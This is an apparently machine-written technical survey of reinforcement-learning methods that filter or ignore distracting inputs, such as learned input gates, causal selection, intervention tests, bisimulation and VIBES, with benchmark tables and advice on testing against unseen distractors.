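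A network with gates cannot represent anything new, because an ordinary network could multiply its first-layer weights by the same numbers. The gates only change how it learns. Senapati and Hanna's regression problem, in which a distractor competes with the bias term, shows how. Let w be the weight on the distractor, g its gate, and E the average of the prediction error times the distractor. Gradient descent with step size α makes the changes

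```
change in w = −α · g · E
change in θ = −α · w · g (1 − g) · E
```

Dividing the second line by the first gives dθ = w (1 − g) dw. Since 1/(1 − g) = 1 + e^θ, integrating shows that, for small steps,

```
θ + e^θ − w²/2  stays constant
```

The gate therefore opens as the weight moves away from 0 in either direction and closes as it moves back. If a relevant input needs a total weight of 1 and its own weight starts at 0, its gate rises from 0.50 to about 0.63. If a distractor's weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0, its gate falls only to 0.48. The analysis predicts which gates will be more open, but it doesn't explain why some trained agents close their distractor gates almost completely. Possible causes are noisy updates and the many first-layer weights that share each gate.

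Senapati and Hanna tested the gates on 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite with 40 distractors. Twenty were linear functions of the agent's action, and twenty were random values varying around fixed averages. They trained SAC and TD3 for a million steps and PPO for three million, with ten seeds each. Averaged over the tasks, the distractors lowered the return of all three algorithms, and the gates recovered much of the loss. On `reacher_hard`, all but two of SAC's gates ended close to 0 or 1. On a harder swimming task, the gates stayed between 0 and 1, though the relevant inputs still ranked above the distractors.

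The actor and the critic can share one set of gates, but only one network's loss should train it. Training the gates on the actor's loss alone or the critic's loss alone worked about equally well, and so did giving each network its own gates. When both losses trained one shared set, the gates became useless and the return fell to nearly zero.

Senapati and Hanna attribute this to conflicting gradients. An input can matter to the critic but not to the actor. In the earlier curtain example, the weather changes how much opening the curtain is worth but not whether to open it. Such a conflict would explain a poor compromise better than a total collapse. Another possible cause is that the actor learns by raising the critic's estimate of its actions. If the actor's loss can also change the critic's gates, training can raise the estimate by distorting the critic's input without improving the action.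 Senapati and Hanna did not test this explanation.

Other recent designs change how the gates start or make inputs compete for weight. *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States* (2026) starts with every input selected and trains the gates on the critic's loss, because a redundant input may still make values easier to estimate. Gates for inputs that the experimenter already knows are necessary stay fixed at 1. *TransMASK* (2026), which studies agents that imitate an expert, divides a fixed total weight among the inputs, so raising the weight on a distractor lowers the weight on something useful, which doesn't happen with independent gates.

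### A mask for images

*MaDi* adds a small network that computes a new soft mask for every frame and dims the pixels it treats as irrelevant. A fixed gate on each pixel would not work because the robot moves around the image. The critic's loss trains the network, so nobody has to label the robot's pixels. The network adds only about 0.2% to the agent's parameters.

The reward signal alone does little to teach the agent to dim a background that never changes. Training therefore blends random photographs into the images used for the critic's updates. The background pixels then change while the value of the robot's situation stays the same, so dimming them makes that value easier for the critic to estimate.

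In an experiment with six tasks, agents trained for 500,000 steps on clean scenes and were then tested on scenes with videos in the background.

| Average return with videos | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Training on clean images only | 175 | 183 |
| Training with blended photographs | 481 | 664 |

The mask added only 8 points by itself, but 183 when the training images included photographs. With the mask, the return more than doubled on the task of catching a ball in a cup, but was slightly lower on `walker_walk` (504, compared with 526 without it).

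*MaDi* also reports a test in which a physical robot arm with a camera at its tip had to approach a red dot on a screen. With videos playing on the screen, the arm earned 0.74 per step near the end of an episode, compared with 0.47 for the same method without the mask. It earned 1.95 on the plain screen, so the videos still reduced its reward by more than half.

On state vectors, Senapati and Hanna's fixed gates did better than MaDi's observation-dependent mask with SAC and about as well with TD3. Senapati and Hanna suggest that a mask of this kind can overfit to accidental details. This is plausible when the same inputs are irrelevant at every step, but it is not a reason to prefer fixed gates for images.

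### Working backwards from the reward

A different approach is to find out what affects the reward, then what affects those inputs, and so on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM). It measures how much worse a model predicts the reward r without input j:

```
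importance_j = average of log [ p(r | all inputs, a) / p(r | all inputs except j, a) ]
```

CBM keeps the inputs whose importance exceeds a threshold. It then uses the same test to find and add inputs that help predict the next values of those it kept. The resulting hard mask includes every input that affects the reward directly or through other inputs. It should therefore keep the ball in Reacher and drop the counter in Walsh and colleagues' grid world. Wang and colleagues developed CBM partly because an earlier method kept mainly what the agent could control, which would lead a self-driving car to ignore traffic lights.

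CBM was tested with 20 action-driven and 20 random distractors. SAC with CBM learned almost as fast as the oracle agent on the block-picking, cheetah and walker tasks. In a stacking task, CBM also excluded the other movable blocks, which the robot could push but did not need.

These results depend on accurate models. When a conventional model predicted each variable's next value directly, CBM classified only 53% of the variables correctly in the picking task, even when given the true causes of reward. A model that scored many possible next values raised this to 96%. Senapati and Hanna found that CBM performed close to their gates on the cheetah and walker, but fell well behind on average across their 12 tasks.

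CBM also tests inputs one at a time, so it may drop both copies of a duplicated reading.

In *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023) also work backwards from the reward, using recorded data. For each variable, they generate a fake one with similar statistics but no additional information about the reward. They keep a real variable only if it is more useful than its fake by a wide enough margin, which limits the expected share of false selections. They then look for variables that predict the ones they kept.

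In a simulation with 20 variables, the first affected the reward and the second affected only the first. Selecting variables that predicted the immediate reward found only the first. Selecting variables that predicted the reward and the whole next state found both, but also included nine irrelevant variables that predicted only their own future values. Working backwards from the reward, by selecting variables that predicted it and then variables that predicted those, found only the two relevant variables.

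Ma and colleagues also applied the method to hospital records of patients with sepsis. It kept 3 of 47 variables, and the resulting treatment policy had an estimated return of 0.31, compared with −2.34 for a policy that used all 47. Another selection method also kept three variables, but its policy scored −1.26, so having fewer inputs does not alone explain the improvement. All three returns are estimates from past records, since nobody tried the policies on patients.

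### Randomizing the actions

Filters that rely on reward have little to learn from until the agent earns some. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing which inputs respond to the agent's actions. Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery, works as follows:

1. Run 80 episodes of 200 steps with a simple policy whose actions follow sine waves and respond weakly to the state.
2. Run another 80 episodes with completely random actions.
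3. For each input, measure its average movement over 1, 5 and 10 steps in every episode.
4. Use a Welch t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, to check whether the movement differs between the two sets.
5. Correct for the number of tests, and keep the inputs that still show a difference.

The movement over h steps is

```
movement_i = average of |x_i(t + h) − x_i(t)|        for h = 1, 5, 10
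```

The correction matters because testing 50 distractors at three values of h takes 150 tests, and at a 5% threshold about 7.5 of them would give false positives. Liu and colleagues first multiply each input's smallest p-value by 3 to account for the three values of h. They then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the 67 inputs. They sort the p-values, find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 · k/67, and keep the inputs with the k smallest p-values. This procedure is meant to limit the expected share of false selections to 5%.

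The two sets of episodes take 2 × 80 × 200 = 32,000 steps. This is about 11% of the 300,000 steps that Liu and colleagues then used to train each agent, but the experimenter has to collect the episodes only once for each set of inputs. The whole procedure takes two to three minutes on one processor core.

On average over the 12 settings of the main benchmark, the filter kept 95% of the real readings, and 95% of the inputs it kept were real. On the hopper, it kept only 75% of the real readings. The table shows average returns for SAC with 50 distractors.

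| Task | Full-observation | Intervention test | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| `reacher_hard` | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| `cheetah_run` | 113 | 479 | 472 |
| `finger_spin` | 365 | 587 | 775 |
| `walker_walk` | 902 | 792 | 785 |

The filter restored the oracle agent's return on the reacher and cheetah tasks. It gave no benefit on the walker task, where 50 distractors had done no harm.

Randomizing the actions helps most when the distractors and the actions share a hidden cause. Suppose a hidden signal with a standard deviation of 1 affects both the action and a distractor, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. A real reading equals the action plus noise of standard deviation 1. The distractor then has a correlation of 0.80 with the action, and the real reading has a correlation of 0.75. A filter based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty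 about another, would rank the distractor higher. If the actions are random, the hidden signal no longer affects them, so the distractor is no longer correlated with the action, but the real reading still is.

Liu and colleagues tested this with the hidden signal described earlier, which drives 12 distractors. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of kept inputs that are real with the share of real inputs that are kept. A perfect filter scores 1.

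| Method | No hidden signal | Hidden signal drives actions and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention test | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Predicting the action from the observations around it | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Mutual information with the action | 0.92 | 0.40 |

With the hidden signal, selecting inputs by mutual information kept an average of 8.5 of the 12 distractors, even though Liu and colleagues gave every method except their own the number of inputs to keep.

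False selections in this experiment averaged 8.7%, above the intended 5%, probably because the tests on different inputs were not independent. The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli correction eliminated the false selections and reduced the share of real readings found only slightly, from 97.5% to 95.4%.

The test can miss an input if actions change its average level but not its step-to-step movement. When Liu and colleagues added six such inputs, the movement test found at most 7% of them on average. When they also compared each input's average level, they found all six in every run. The test also relies on random actions, which may be unsafe on a physical robot and may never reach the states where an input starts to respond.

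### Control is the wrong criterion for relevance

The main objection to the intervention test is that it finds what the agent can control, which may not be what the task requires. Even a perfect test of this kind could remove a necessary input and keep a useless one.

In the Control Suite's version of Reacher, the observation gives the target's position relative to the fingertip. If the target is 10 centimeters along a line and the fingertip moves from 2 to 5 centimeters, the relative position changes from 8 to 5, so the test can detect that the agent's actions affect it. If the observation gave the target's absolute position instead, that value would stay at 10 whatever the arm did, and the test would discard it. The agent would then have to guess where to reach, as in the earlier example with the ball on the left or right. Comparing the average position between the two sets of episodes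 would not help, because the target's position has the same distribution in both.

The same problem arises with a traffic light, the wind on a sailing boat and the time left in an episode. CBM's predecessor, *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022), is somewhat safer because it also keeps uncontrollable inputs that change the effects of the agent's actions. It would keep the wind but could still discard the traffic light.

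The test would also keep distractors that respond to actions. It should keep all 20 action-driven distractors in Senapati and Hanna's set-up, since Liu and colleagues found that it detects inputs with only about 5% action influence. The agent would then receive these 20 distractors along with `reacher_hard`'s six real readings, so only 23% of its 26 inputs would be relevant.

Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures do not address either problem. They counted an input as correct if it was one of the task's original readings, which they took to be the inputs that actions can affect. The distractors in their main benchmark were all exogenous, so in these tasks, choosing the inputs the agent can affect gives almost the same answer as choosing the inputs it needs.

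Selecting by control still has advantages. The test needs no reward, so it can help an agent that has never succeeded. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* argues that a robot with many tasks should keep everything it can control, because a later task may require it to move an object that is irrelevant now. Keeping a distractor also usually does less harm than removing a target, since an agent may learn to ignore the distractor but cannot recover an input that a hard mask has removed.

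An experimenter can reduce the risk by adding back targets, clocks and any other uncontrollable input that appears in the reward or affects the robot. A learned gate could then handle the remaining controllable distractors, though Liu and colleagues did not test this combination. Another option is to avoid hard masks. *Masked IRL* (2025), which learns reward functions from demonstrations and language, adds noise to supposedly irrelevant inputs and penalizes the model if its predicted reward changes. The inputs remain available, so a mistake in the mask does less damage.

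### Choosing a filter

The published returns for these methods come from tests with different distractors, so they do not establish an overall ranking. The choice among the methods depends mainly on what information the experimenter has before training.

| Situation | Filter to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| State vector, frequent reward | A learned gate | Only one loss trains each set of gates |
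| Thousands of independent noise inputs | A sparse input layer, compared with a gate | The inputs are centered and on similar scales |
| Rare reward, and random actions are safe | The intervention test | No target, clock or other necessary input is missing |
| Recorded data only | Sequential knockoffs | The recordings include enough reward and variety |
| Several tasks with the same physics | CBM | Its models are accurate, and it has not dropped both copies of an input |
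| Camera images | MaDi | The training images include varied backgrounds |

None of the filters for state vectors works well on inputs that a random projection has mixed.

With any filter, it helps to train the oracle agent on only the relevant inputs that the filter kept. If its return falls, the filter has removed information needed for the task. If its return holds but the filtered agent still does badly, the remaining distractors are the more likely cause. The full-observation agent should also get any extra steps that the filter used, such as the 32,000 for the intervention test, so that the filtered agent doesn't benefit from more experience.

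## Training representations that discard distractors

Researchers can change how the encoder learns instead of filtering its inputs. Reward alone often trains the encoder poorly, so they add a second objective, which largely determines what information the encoder keeps.

A simple example shows the differences. A camera films an arm in front of a screen that plays a video. The arm is at position p on a line, and a target stays at position g for the whole episode. Each action moves the arm one position left or right or leaves it in place. The reward is −|p − g|, so it is highest when the arm is on the target. A good policy needs the signed difference p − g, which gives the direction to move, but it does not need the video. In the formulas below, φ(o) is the representation of an image o, and o' is the image one step later.

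### Reconstruction

Dreamer and many other world models train the encoder together with a decoder that redraws the image:

```
loss = Σ over pixels (pixel − redrawn pixel)²
```

A reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally. Suppose an 84 × 84 image has 400 pixels of arm, 50 of target and 6,606 of video, each with a variance of 1. Ignoring the target adds 50 to the loss, while ignoring the video adds 6,606. If the representation has limited capacity, explaining just 1% of the video's variance reduces the loss by 66, which is more than encoding the target's exact position would.

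In *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained Dreamer models of three sizes on a simulated cheetah. With a plain background, the smallest model did almost as well as the largest. With a complex background, all three did much worse, and larger models achieved higher returns. The task had not changed, so the background was probably using most of the models' capacity.

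Reconstruction still has one real advantage. It trains the encoder at every step, even if the agent has never earned a reward.

### Reward prediction

A network can instead predict the reward r from the representation and the action:

```
loss = (predicted reward − r)²
```

Storing the video doesn't help an encoder predict reward, but an encoder trained only to predict reward can discard information the agent needs. When the arm is three positions from the target, the reward is −3 on either side. An encoder that keeps only the distance |p − g| therefore predicts the reward perfectly, but the agent can't tell which side of the target the arm is on. Fu and colleagues give the example of a humanoid whose reward depends on its center of mass moving forward. The agent may need the pose of the humanoid's limbs to choose its next action, even though predicting the reward doesn't require it.

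Sparse reward makes the problem worse. If the arm earns 1 on the target and 0 everywhere else, an encoder that outputs a constant has no prediction error until the first success. If one step in a hundred then brings reward, always predicting 0 still gives a mean squared error of only 0.01. Training the encoder to predict long-term value would help it capture more of the relevant information, but Fu and colleagues warn that bootstrapped values can be an unstable training signal.

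### Predicting the next representation

*Self-prediction* trains the encoder so that a model can work out the next representation from the present one and the action:

```
loss = −log P( φ(o') | φ(o), a )
```

By itself, this loss has a trivial solution, because an encoder that maps every image to the same vector makes its next output perfectly predictable. Adding reward prediction rules that out, and self-prediction makes the encoder keep information that reward prediction alone would let it discard. Suppose the encoder keeps only the distance, which is now 3, and the arm moves right. The next distance is 2 if the target is on the right and 4 if it is on the left. The encoder must also record the side to make the next distance predictable, so the two losses together preserve p − g. Luo and colleagues note that exact reward prediction and exact self-prediction are the two conditions for a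 bisimulation.

Neither loss trains the encoder to discard a predictable video, because if each frame is determined by the one before, the encoder can store the current frame and predict the next one without error. An encoder that stores static, however, cannot predict the next frame and incurs a prediction error at every step.

With some predictive methods, encoding the video lowers the training loss. *Contrastive* learning trains a network to pick the real next image from among decoys. With seven decoys from other episodes, guessing gives an average loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. An encoder that recognizes the video can bring this close to zero without representing the arm. Efroni and colleagues describe a related failure in their park example. A classifier that separates real transitions from fake ones can use the positions of the ducks, so it represents each place on the path many times,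 once for each arrangement of ducks.

### Predicting the agent's action

The encoder can also learn by working out which action the agent took between two images:

```
loss = −log P( a | φ(o), φ(o') )
```

The action can be inferred from the arm's movement, but not from the video or from the target, which stays in the same place whatever the agent does. An encoder trained only to infer the action can therefore discard both the video and the target, leaving the agent without information about where to reach.

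One-step action prediction can even lose part of the arm's position. Suppose the encoder outputs only the remainder when the position p is divided by 3. A move to the right raises the remainder by 1 and a move to the left lowers it by 1, with 0 following 2. Every action can be identified from the change in the remainder, but positions 0, 3 and 6 get the same code. Efroni and colleagues proved that one-step action prediction can merge different relevant states in this way.

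Looking further ahead exposes the mistake. After three steps, an arm that moved right every time is six positions from one that moved left every time, but the remainders are equal. To tell these two sequences apart, the encoder has to keep more of p. The algorithm in Efroni and colleagues, Predictive Path Elimination, builds on this idea. It starts with an empty sequence of actions, or *path*, and repeats four steps:

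1. Extend every path it has kept by each possible action.
2. Follow randomly chosen paths many times and record the final image.
3. Train a classifier to predict from the image which path the agent followed.
4. If the classifier's probabilities for two paths are nearly the same across the data, delete one of the paths.

Suppose the arm starts at 0 and can only move left (L) or right (R). The paths LL, LR, RL and RR end at −2, 0, 0 and 2. When the arm is back at 0, the classifier gives LR and RL a probability of one half each, whatever is on the screen. The average gap between those two is 0. Between LL and LR it is

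```
¼ · |1 − 0| + ½ · |0 − ½| + ¼ · 0 = 0.5
```

where the three terms cover images of the arm at −2, 0 and 2. The algorithm deletes a path when the gap is at most 5/8 divided by the number of paths, or 0.16 here, so it removes RL and keeps the rest. After ten steps it has 11 paths, one for each position the arm can reach, out of 1,024 possible sequences.

The guarantee described earlier, which is based on this method, requires a nearly deterministic start and nearly deterministic movement, because a path that could end in several places would not identify one of them. A target that the simulator places at random breaks this condition. The classifier would also treat two images that differ only in the target as the same, since both are equally likely after any path. The guarantee is strong for finding out where an agent can go, but it doesn't extend to tasks like Reacher.

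### Matching distances to behavior

A bisimulation loss compares two images, o₁ and o₂. It makes the distance between their representations match a number D that measures how differently the two situations turn out:

```
D = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · (distance between the predicted next representations)
loss = ( ‖φ(o₁) − φ(o₂)‖ − D )²
```

Under a policy that always moves toward the target, an arm at distance 3 earns −3, −2, −1 and then 0, while an arm at distance 1 earns −1 and then 0. The rewards differ by 2, 2 and 1 over the first three steps, so with γ = 0.9, D should be 2 + 0.9 · 2 + 0.81 · 1 = 4.61. If two images differ only in the video, the rewards are the same at every step and D is 0. The loss then pushes the two representations together, which none of the prediction losses above does directly.

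That argument assumes a policy that already ignores the video. The exact bisimulation metric compares states under every action and always gives 0 for two states that differ only in the video, but it is very hard to estimate. The methods that Luo and colleagues tested instead compare behavior under the current policy. If the arm moves right whenever a car appears on the screen, images with and without the car lead to different rewards. D is then positive, and the loss trains the encoder to keep information about the car.

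Comparing states under the current policy can also merge states that need different actions. A good policy earns the same rewards whether it starts three positions to the left of the target or three to the right, so D between these two states is 0. Their best actions are opposite, so some other loss has to keep their representations apart.

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), an influential method of this kind, represents the predicted next state as a normal distribution, because the distance between two such distributions has a simple formula. It also uses reward prediction and self-prediction. In *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) point out that a bisimulation loss depends on an accurate model of what happens next, and that with an approximate model the representation may keep unnecessary detail. Their method, HRSSM, adds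 masking to DreamerV3. It hides random blocks of a video clip, each spanning several pixels and frames, and trains the encoder to produce the same features as a slowly updated copy that receives the whole clip. This does not require the network to reconstruct the pixels.

The table sums up the example.

| Objective | What it preserves of arm and target | Effect of also storing the video |
|---|---|---|
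| Reconstruction | Both positions, if there is room | Lowers the loss |
| Reward prediction | The distance | None |
| Reward prediction and self-prediction | The signed difference p − g | None if the video is predictable, otherwise raises the loss |
| Contrastive prediction | Whatever helps to identify the next image | Lowers the loss |
| One-step action prediction | Part of the arm's position | None |
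| Multi-step action prediction | The arm's position | None |
| Bisimulation loss for the current policy | At least the distance | Raises the loss if the policy ignores the video |

Where the effect is "none", the training loss does not push the encoder to store or remove the video. Removing it requires a representation with limited capacity or another loss.

### World models with a separate place for distractors

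Some world models keep reconstruction but give the distractors a representation of their own. In Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), the method of Fu and colleagues, a task model and a distractor model each draw a full image. A learned mask M, with values between 0 and 1, combines the two:

```
image = M · task image + (1 − M) · distractor image
```

The two models learn from different losses:

```
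task model       = error of combined image + reward error + KL
distractor model = error of combined image + λ₁ · error of its own image
                   − λ₂ · reward error + KL
```

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares each model's representation after the new image arrives with the model's earlier prediction of it. Because of the minus sign, the distractor model is trained to contain nothing that predicts the reward. The λ₁ term trains it to reconstruct as much of the image as possible. Without that term, the distractor model could stay empty and the task model could reconstruct the whole image. The policy uses only the task model's representation.

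In the example, the distractor model should reconstruct the video, and the task model should reconstruct the arm and target. TIA outperformed Dreamer on several tasks with distracting blocks or gray driving videos. It also outperformed a version of Dreamer that predicted actions instead of reconstructing images. But TIA is sensitive to the balance between λ₁ and λ₂. If the distractor model takes over the reconstruction, the task model no longer captures the robot. If the distractor model captures nothing, TIA reduces to Dreamer. One pair of settings worked across six Atari games, but the simulated robots needed different settings for different tasks. TIA also relies on rewards early in training to divide the image between the two models, when rewards are rare and noisy.

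TIA also assumes that the task and the distractor evolve independently and that a mask can separate them in the image, but a shaking camera moves the robot and the background together. Wang and colleagues, who developed the rival method Denoised MDPs, showed one example in which TIA's task model kept the camera's movement and another in which TIA treated the robot's position as noise and the background as signal. Denoised MDPs separated signal from noise correctly in both, but Wang and colleagues chose which examples to show.

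Denoised MDPs divide the representation into three parts. Part y evolves without the agent's influence, part z affects neither the reward nor the other parts, and part x holds everything else. The loss is

```
image and reward error + α · ( KL_x + β · KL_y + β · KL_z )        with β between 0 and 1
```

Each KL term penalizes the new information that an image adds to that part. If β is 0.25, the penalty for the same detail is four times as large in x as in y or z, so the video moves to y or z. The target has to stay in x, for the same reason as the ball in Reacher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if a hidden process drives both the task and a distractor, all three end up in x.

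Distractors that look like the robot are another hard case. *AD3* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) considers a second robot of the same shape that the agent cannot control. TIA can mistake one robot for the other, and the second robot covers too few pixels to be identified as the distractor by an objective that rewards drawing as much of the image as possible. AD3 infers an *implicit action* for the distractor, which accounts for the changes that the agent's own action does not explain. One world model takes the agent's actions as input, and the other takes the implicit actions. The method tightly limits the information in each implicit action so that it cannot just copy the next image.

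All of these methods still spend capacity on the video. They only keep it away from the policy.

### How much do bisimulation losses add?

Methods with a bisimulation loss usually include other losses and network changes, so a high return doesn't show that the bisimulation loss caused it. Luo and colleagues compared five such methods with two that lack the loss: plain SAC, and DeepMDP, which adds reward prediction and self-prediction. Their comparison covered 370 combinations of task and noise, 230 with state vectors and 140 with images.

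SimSR performed best on state vectors with independent noise. It combines a bisimulation-style loss with self-prediction and rescales every representation to length 1. SAC and DeepMDP did reasonably well, and DBC was consistently the worst. Luo and colleagues then studied six tasks more closely and added LayerNorm to each method's representation. The table shows each method's average return over those tasks.

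| Method | Losses added to SAC | Original | With LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | None | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | Reward, self-prediction | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Reward, self-prediction, metric | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Reward, self-prediction, metric | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Metric | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Reward, self-prediction, metric | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Self-prediction, metric | 776 | 772 |

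With LayerNorm, DeepMDP matched SimSR without a metric loss. DBC adds a metric loss to the same kinds of prediction loss and the same type of transition model, but it averaged 312, compared with 790 for DeepMDP. SimSR depended heavily on self-prediction, and its returns fell when the researchers stopped that loss from training the encoder.

The results from the isolated encoders described earlier, in which self-prediction beat the metric losses, support the same conclusion. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally brought no improvement. LayerNorm helped the self-prediction encoders substantially and the metric encoders only modestly. Self-prediction and normalization therefore explain much of the gain that earlier work credited to bisimulation losses.

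Part of the reason may be that the metric in the code differs from the one in the theory. The theoretical metric compares rewards under the current policy, but the agent computes them from stored experience that older policies collected. The predicted next states are approximate, and the critic's loss also trains the same encoder.

These findings don't rule out metric losses. RAP did best on most of the image tasks, and the study tested only methods built on SAC. Luo and colleagues suggest designing metric losses that help beyond self-prediction and normalization. A new method with a metric loss should at least beat DeepMDP with LayerNorm, a simple baseline that is easy to overlook.

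### VIBES

VIBES, the method in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, aims at the bisimulation grouping without estimating any distances. It replaces Dreamer's reconstruction loss with an objective that training tries to maximize. With z for the present representation and z' for the next one, each step contributes

```
log [ P(z' | z, a) / Q(z' | full history, a) ]  +  log P(r | z, a)
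```

P(z' | z, a) comes from an ordinary model that receives only the current representation and the action. Q comes from an *adversary*, a network that also receives all the earlier images. If the adversary predicts better, the representation has lost information that would help predict future representations.

Suppose again that the encoder keeps only the distance to the target. When the arm moves right from distance 3, the ordinary model assigns probability 0.5 to both 2 and 4. The adversary also has access to which side the target was on, so it predicts the correct distance with probability 1. The first term is then log(0.5/1), a penalty of 0.69, which the encoder can avoid by recording the side. If the target instead jumped to a random place, neither network could predict where, so the encoder would incur no penalty for recording where it landed, though it would under plain self-prediction.

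Storing the video does not worsen the objective either, provided that both networks predict it equally well. The paper states that its theorems do not imply that distractors disappear, since an encoder that kept the whole history would also satisfy them. The pressure to discard distractors comes from a bottleneck. The representation is a vector of 50 numbers, which the encoder scales to length 1 before adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise limits how much information the representation can carry, so keeping the video leaves less room for details that improve the objective.

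The noise that creates this pressure also weakens the theory. If the encoder could meet both conditions exactly, the best solution would be a bisimulation. The noise prevents this, because any representation could in principle have come from any situation. The objective then measures how far the encoder falls short of the conditions, but the paper does not derive a bound on lost return from that shortfall.

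The main test used the easy dynamic setting of the Distracting Control Suite. Agents trained for 500,000 steps and were then evaluated with four videos that had not appeared in training. The table shows average returns over six tasks with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 ± 29 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 ± 27 |
| HRSSM | 599 ± 58 |
| VIBES's network with reconstruction | 417 ± 49 |
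| DreamerV3 | 277 ± 10 |
| DBC | 68 ± 12 |

The agents that scored 701 and 417 give the most informative comparison, because they share a network and differ mainly in the objective. The gap between 417 and 277 must come from something else, such as the bottleneck, since both agents reconstruct images. Without the adversary, VIBES combines reward prediction and self-prediction with a bottleneck, and it still did as well as HRSSM. That fits what Luo and colleagues found with DeepMDP.

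More than half of VIBES's lead over HRSSM comes from one task, `reacher_easy`, where VIBES scored 930 and HRSSM scored 598. On the other five tasks, VIBES averaged 655 and HRSSM 599, and none of the individual differences is statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that many methods mainly capture what the agent's actions influence, and so represent Reacher's randomly placed target poorly. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, which could be done by probing each encoder for the target's position.

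On `walker_walk`, however, reconstruction with VIBES's own network averaged 639, compared with 574 for the full method, though the difference could be due to chance.

The objective also works without images. On a simulated swimmer with 100 segments and 401 numerical inputs, VIBES learned faster than DreamerV3, with four runs per method. The task had no added distractors, so this result shows only that the method can handle many inputs.

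### Where reconstruction still does well

DreamerV3 and VIBES did not differ significantly in their returns on Realistic ManiSkill, and both averaged far higher returns than the older methods designed for distractors. The table shows averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Method | Lift Cube | Turn Faucet |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 607 ± 10 | 851 ± 70 |
| VIBES | 562 ± 69 | 757 ± 76 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 509 ± 81 | 365 ± 261 |
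| HRSSM | 284 ± 68 | 278 ± 78 |
| TIA | 274 ± 196 | 47 ± 26 |
| Denoised MDPs | 155 ± 80 | 71 ± 31 |

DreamerV3 trained on about 203,000 steps of experience and VIBES on 100,000, because the researchers matched the number of network updates rather than the amount of experience. The bottom three rows come from the earlier HRSSM experiments. TIA and Denoised MDPs also build on older versions of Dreamer, which may explain part of their lower performance. Still, a method that reconstructs every pixel performed well with realistic rooms behind the robot.

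The backgrounds probably explain why DreamerV3 does well in one benchmark and badly in the other. Identifying one of the 88 still scenes takes only about 6.5 bits (log₂ 88), so once a network has learned the scenes, it needs little room in the representation to redraw one. A moving video behind a drifting camera adds new detail in every frame. Testing this explanation would require running the same tasks with still and moving backgrounds.

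Islam and Huber's TaskSense keeps reconstruction but limits it to part of the image. It divides a 64 × 64 image into an 8 × 8 grid and uses the previous representation to predict how much each cell matters. It then dims the cells with low weights before encoding, and the decoder reconstructs only the dimmed image. One penalty discourages keeping many cells. On its own, this penalty would favor a black image, so a second loss requires the dimmed image to keep enough detail to infer the agent's last action.

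The table gives average returns over six tasks.

| | TaskSense | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean background | 708 | 777 |
| Distracting background | 490 | 397 |

TaskSense improves some results with distractors but lowers some scores on clean images. Islam and Huber describe its clean results as matching DreamerV3's, but it scored 755 to DreamerV3's 885 on `cheetah_run` and 474 to 724 on `walker_run`. The action-prediction loss may be one cause. On the cheetah task, the mask concentrated on the legs, which reveal the action, and suppressed the torso. TaskSense also didn't help on every task with distractors. Both methods scored below 2 on the hopper and below 150 on the cart and pole.

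Islam and Huber acknowledge that the features that reveal an action may differ from those that matter for long-term reward. Their tasks could hardly test for this difference because none has a separate target for the robot to reach. Reacher, which does, would be a natural next test.

### When the reward changes

Like the encoder that drops the color of a cup, an ideal encoder for reaching the target can fail on a later task. It keeps only p − g because the old reward depended only on that difference, so it drops the arm's own position, which the agent controls completely. Suppose the new task is to move the arm to position 5, wherever the target is. If p − g is 3, the arm could be at 5 with the target at 2, or at 8 with the target at 5, so the agent can't tell whether it has arrived.

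VIBES's encoder for Reacher has the same weakness. It ignores rotations that turn the arm and target together, but a task that required the arm to point north would need that angle. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* lists this among the method's limitations and says that the agent must relearn its representation for each new reward. It contrasts VIBES with DreamerV4, which learns from unlabeled video without being trained for a particular task and needs a much larger model and dataset.

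An encoder trained by action prediction has the opposite problem. It keeps p, so it supports the new task, but it could never have supported the old one. The algorithm of Efroni and colleagues explores without using reward. It finds a way to reach every relevant state, and the agent can then plan for any reward that depends on those states. Bisimulation can't help with this before the first reward arrives, because until then it has no basis for distinguishing any two states.

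Separated world models are an intermediate case. Their distractor parts still have to help reconstruct the image, so the model retains much of what the policy ignores. If a later task rewarded the robot for responding to a car on the screen, the agent might recover information about the car from those parts, though none of the experiments above tested this.

An experimenter who expects the reward to change can keep the raw images as well as the representations. If the new reward can be calculated for old steps, the experimenter can start retraining the encoder on stored experience before the robot moves again. If it can't, it is safer to use an objective that retains more information than the first task requires, although this requires a larger network and may lower the return when backgrounds move.

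## Testing on unseen distractors

VIBES scored 701 on the Distracting Control Suite when tested with background videos that were not used in training. Such a score depends on how well the agent learned the task among distractors and how well its behavior carries over to new ones. An experimenter can separate these two factors by measuring three returns.

### Training and test splits

| Trained with | Tested with | What the return shows |
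|---|---|---|
| No distractors (oracle agent) | No distractors | What the algorithm can achieve |
| Training distractors | The same distractors, in new episodes | How well the agent learned among distractors |
| Training distractors | Held-out distractors | How much of that survives when the distractors are new |

```
learning loss = oracle return − return with training distractors
transfer loss = return with training distractors − return with held-out distractors
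```

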